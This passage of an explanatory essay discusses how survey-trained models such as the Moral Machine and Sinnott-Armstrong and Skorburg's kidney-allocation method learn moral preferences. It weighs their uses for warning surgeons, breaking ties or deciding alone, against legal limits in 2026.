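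The Moral Machine's creators defend simplified scenarios as a way to study a few important aspects of a decision. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they add that such scenarios should not distract from how driverless cars distribute risk on the road. Their defence is good for the experiment as psychology, but it doesn't address Jaques's objection, because a designer needs to know what people think of the rule as a whole.

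### The public and the experts

Most respondents have never studied road safety or transplant medicine, and many will never bear the consequences of their answers. The Moral Machine's creators agree that experts are usually better placed to make policy, but ask how experts can know the public's interests without consulting the public. Experts can also contradict themselves. Germany's commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but prohibited offsetting victims against one another. The creators suggest that policymakers could use citizens' preferences as a tiebreaker in such cases. Policymakers who reject a popular preference would at least know they have to explain why.

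On this view, policymakers should treat the survey results as information rather than instructions. The survey's creators write that nobody should translate the results directly into policy or have engineers code them into cars. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019), in *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, reject any role for the results in policy. That seems too strong if it means policymakers should ignore them, because it is useful to know that the public disagrees with a rule, even if the public's reasons are poor.

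The creators' reply fits their original experiment better than the voting system built on its data, because the stated purpose of that system is to automate decisions. Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan worked on both projects. Procaccia describes the voting system as a proof of concept that isn't ready for deployment.

### Leaving out features

Jaques argues that the Moral Machine encourages prejudice by giving visitors little else to base their choices on. If the only visible difference between two people is that one is a doctor and the other is homeless, a visitor who wants a reason for choosing will use that difference. The labels are also poor measures of a person's value to society. For example, "criminal" covers both someone convicted of using marijuana and a mass murderer.

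The creators' slider data support part of this criticism, because the preference for high-status characters disappeared there. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on their choices, so visitors could correct it. Awad and colleagues conclude that people would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their choices.

A designer can exclude such a feature, but deleting its column before fitting the model may not remove its influence. Suppose respondents rate patients by adding one point for each step of better health and one for each step of higher income. If each step of health comes with half a step of income on average, a model fitted without income will give health a weight of 1.5, so income still influences the result through health. It is safer to include income when fitting the model and then set its weight to zero for decisions, which leaves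 health with its proper weight of 1.

### The hybrid method

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to predict what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. They take the idea partly from US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who believed that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Their method is a hybrid because people first choose the morally relevant features, as in a top-down approach, and a computer then learns from people's choices how much each feature matters. Their version for kidney allocation has six main steps.

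1. **Ask which features should count and which should not.** The researchers put both questions to the public, doctors and hospital administrators.
2. **Edit and test the list.** They merge duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that ethicists have proposed. New respondents then check the list, and the researchers sort the features into relevant, irrelevant and controversial ones.
3. **Collect choices.** Respondents choose between patients when the features conflict, for example when one has waited longer and the other would live longer. They can also flip a coin.
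4. **Model each person.** Machine learning estimates which features influence each respondent and how they interact.
5. **Correct for ignorance, confusion and bias.** The researchers vary how much information people receive and how many features they see, and predict what people would choose under better conditions. They hide features such as race, and check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney.
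6. **Combine the models.** The researchers can merge individual models into a group model, though they leave open which way of doing so is best.

In preliminary surveys, almost everyone agreed that urgency, waiting time and the likelihood of success should count. Opinions were more divided on criminal records, mental health and the number of dependents.

To illustrate the fifth step, suppose the researchers tell half the respondents how drinking affects a transplanted kidney. Each daily drink lowers a patient's score by 1.0 among respondents who weren't told and by 0.4 among those who were. The corrected model would use 0.4 for everyone, which assumes that the other half would react to the information in the same way. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that they have not tested all their proposed corrections, and that it may be hard to distinguish a confused respondent from one who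 thinks a feature matters more in some contexts than in others.

The designer's moral judgment enters at several points, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg warn that editing the list of features can let in bias. Controversial features are a harder problem, because the survey shows that people disagree about them but can't settle what to do about it. If the designer includes dependents, childless patients may miss out on kidneys because of a feature that many respondents consider irrelevant. If the designer leaves dependents out, the people who consider them important have no influence on that point.

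The correction for ignorance also depends on which facts the designer thinks people ought to know. Briefings on how alcohol damages kidneys and on the causes of addiction could move answers in opposite directions. Even the list of biases comes partly from a survey, so if most respondents had approved of using race, their answers would have given no reason to exclude it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say designers could exclude such features on other grounds, and designers clearly should exclude race.

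### Four uses and what they demand

| Use | What the model has to predict | What else the use requires |
|---|---|---|
| Studying moral psychology | what the respondents would say | a sample that fits the conclusion |
| Warning a decision-maker | what that person would say after careful thought | time to reconsider and freedom to ignore the warning |
| Breaking ties | which of several equally good options people prefer | agreement that the options are equally good, and features that may legitimately count |
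| Deciding alone | acceptable answers, including in unusual cases | legal authority, reasons for the people affected and a way to correct mistakes |

**Studying moral psychology** makes the fewest demands. Even a prejudiced answer is useful data if the aim is to understand prejudice.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would use the model to **warn a decision-maker**. They describe a transplant surgeon woken at 3 a.m. who had a few minutes to choose a kidney recipient and no time to read the patients' charts. A model trained on hundreds of the surgeon's earlier judgments could show whether the choice was consistent with them. If it wasn't, the surgeon could reconsider or consult a colleague, but would still make the decision.

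The warning's usefulness depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose that 85% of the time the tired surgeon makes the choice they would make after careful thought, and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the surgeon's.

| Model's accuracy | Chance the surgeon is wrong if the model disagrees | Chance the surgeon is wrong if it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25% | 9% |
| 75% | 35% | 6% |
| 90% | 61% | 2% |

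A model that is right 65% of the time, about as accurate as the best Life Jacket models, could still justify a second look. But the model's disagreement alone is enough reason for the surgeon to switch to its choice only if the model is more accurate than the surgeon, which at 65% it isn't. The calculation is also wrong if the model and the surgeon share a bias. A model trained on a surgeon's past choices may have learned the surgeon's bias, and its agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

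Some critics worry that doctors who rely on such a tool would lose their skill at moral judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think this danger is overblown, but they don't test it.

A model used for **breaking ties** needs nearly as much justification as any other allocation rule, even though it decides only between options that are equally good by the main standard, such as the number of transplants in a kidney exchange. Its many small decisions add up to a policy. If 55% of people favour one kind of patient, a model that always follows the majority will favour that kind in every such tie. Over a hundred ties, the other kind would win none, whereas a coin toss would give them about fifty.

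**Deciding alone** demands the most of a model, because nobody checks its answer before it takes effect. The unstable answers in the kidney studies are a particular problem here, since a person might have rejected the same decision a few days later. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would not let an AI completely take over the surgeon's decision in the foreseeable future.

### Legal and professional limits in 2026

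The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It remains in force, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The Commission recently amended the regulation to widen its scope and change several definitions. According to *Top priority*, a post on the university law blog Comenius Blog, the 2022 regulation prohibits the car's software from discriminating by people's personal characteristics when danger to human life is unavoidable.

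A rule against distinguishing between people by personal characteristics would exclude most of what the Moral Machine model learned, including its preferences about age, gender, fitness and social status. The model could perhaps still use the number of people at risk, or the difference between a human and a dog. It is less clear whether crossing against the signal counts as a personal characteristic. The German commission's similar rule is ethical guidance, not a statute.

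Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and run a safety management system. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the regulation sets common safety requirements and a shared method for checking them. A trained model's high score for predicting survey answers would not replace a safety case.

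For organ allocation, the limits depend on the country and the transplant programme. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reported in 2021 that most kidney exchanges based their decisions on medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time. Many people in their surveys also wanted programmes to consider dependents, violent crime and behaviour that had caused the kidney disease. A hospital that added these features through a trained model would be changing its allocation policy, even if it used the model only to break ties, and would need the same approval as for any other change.
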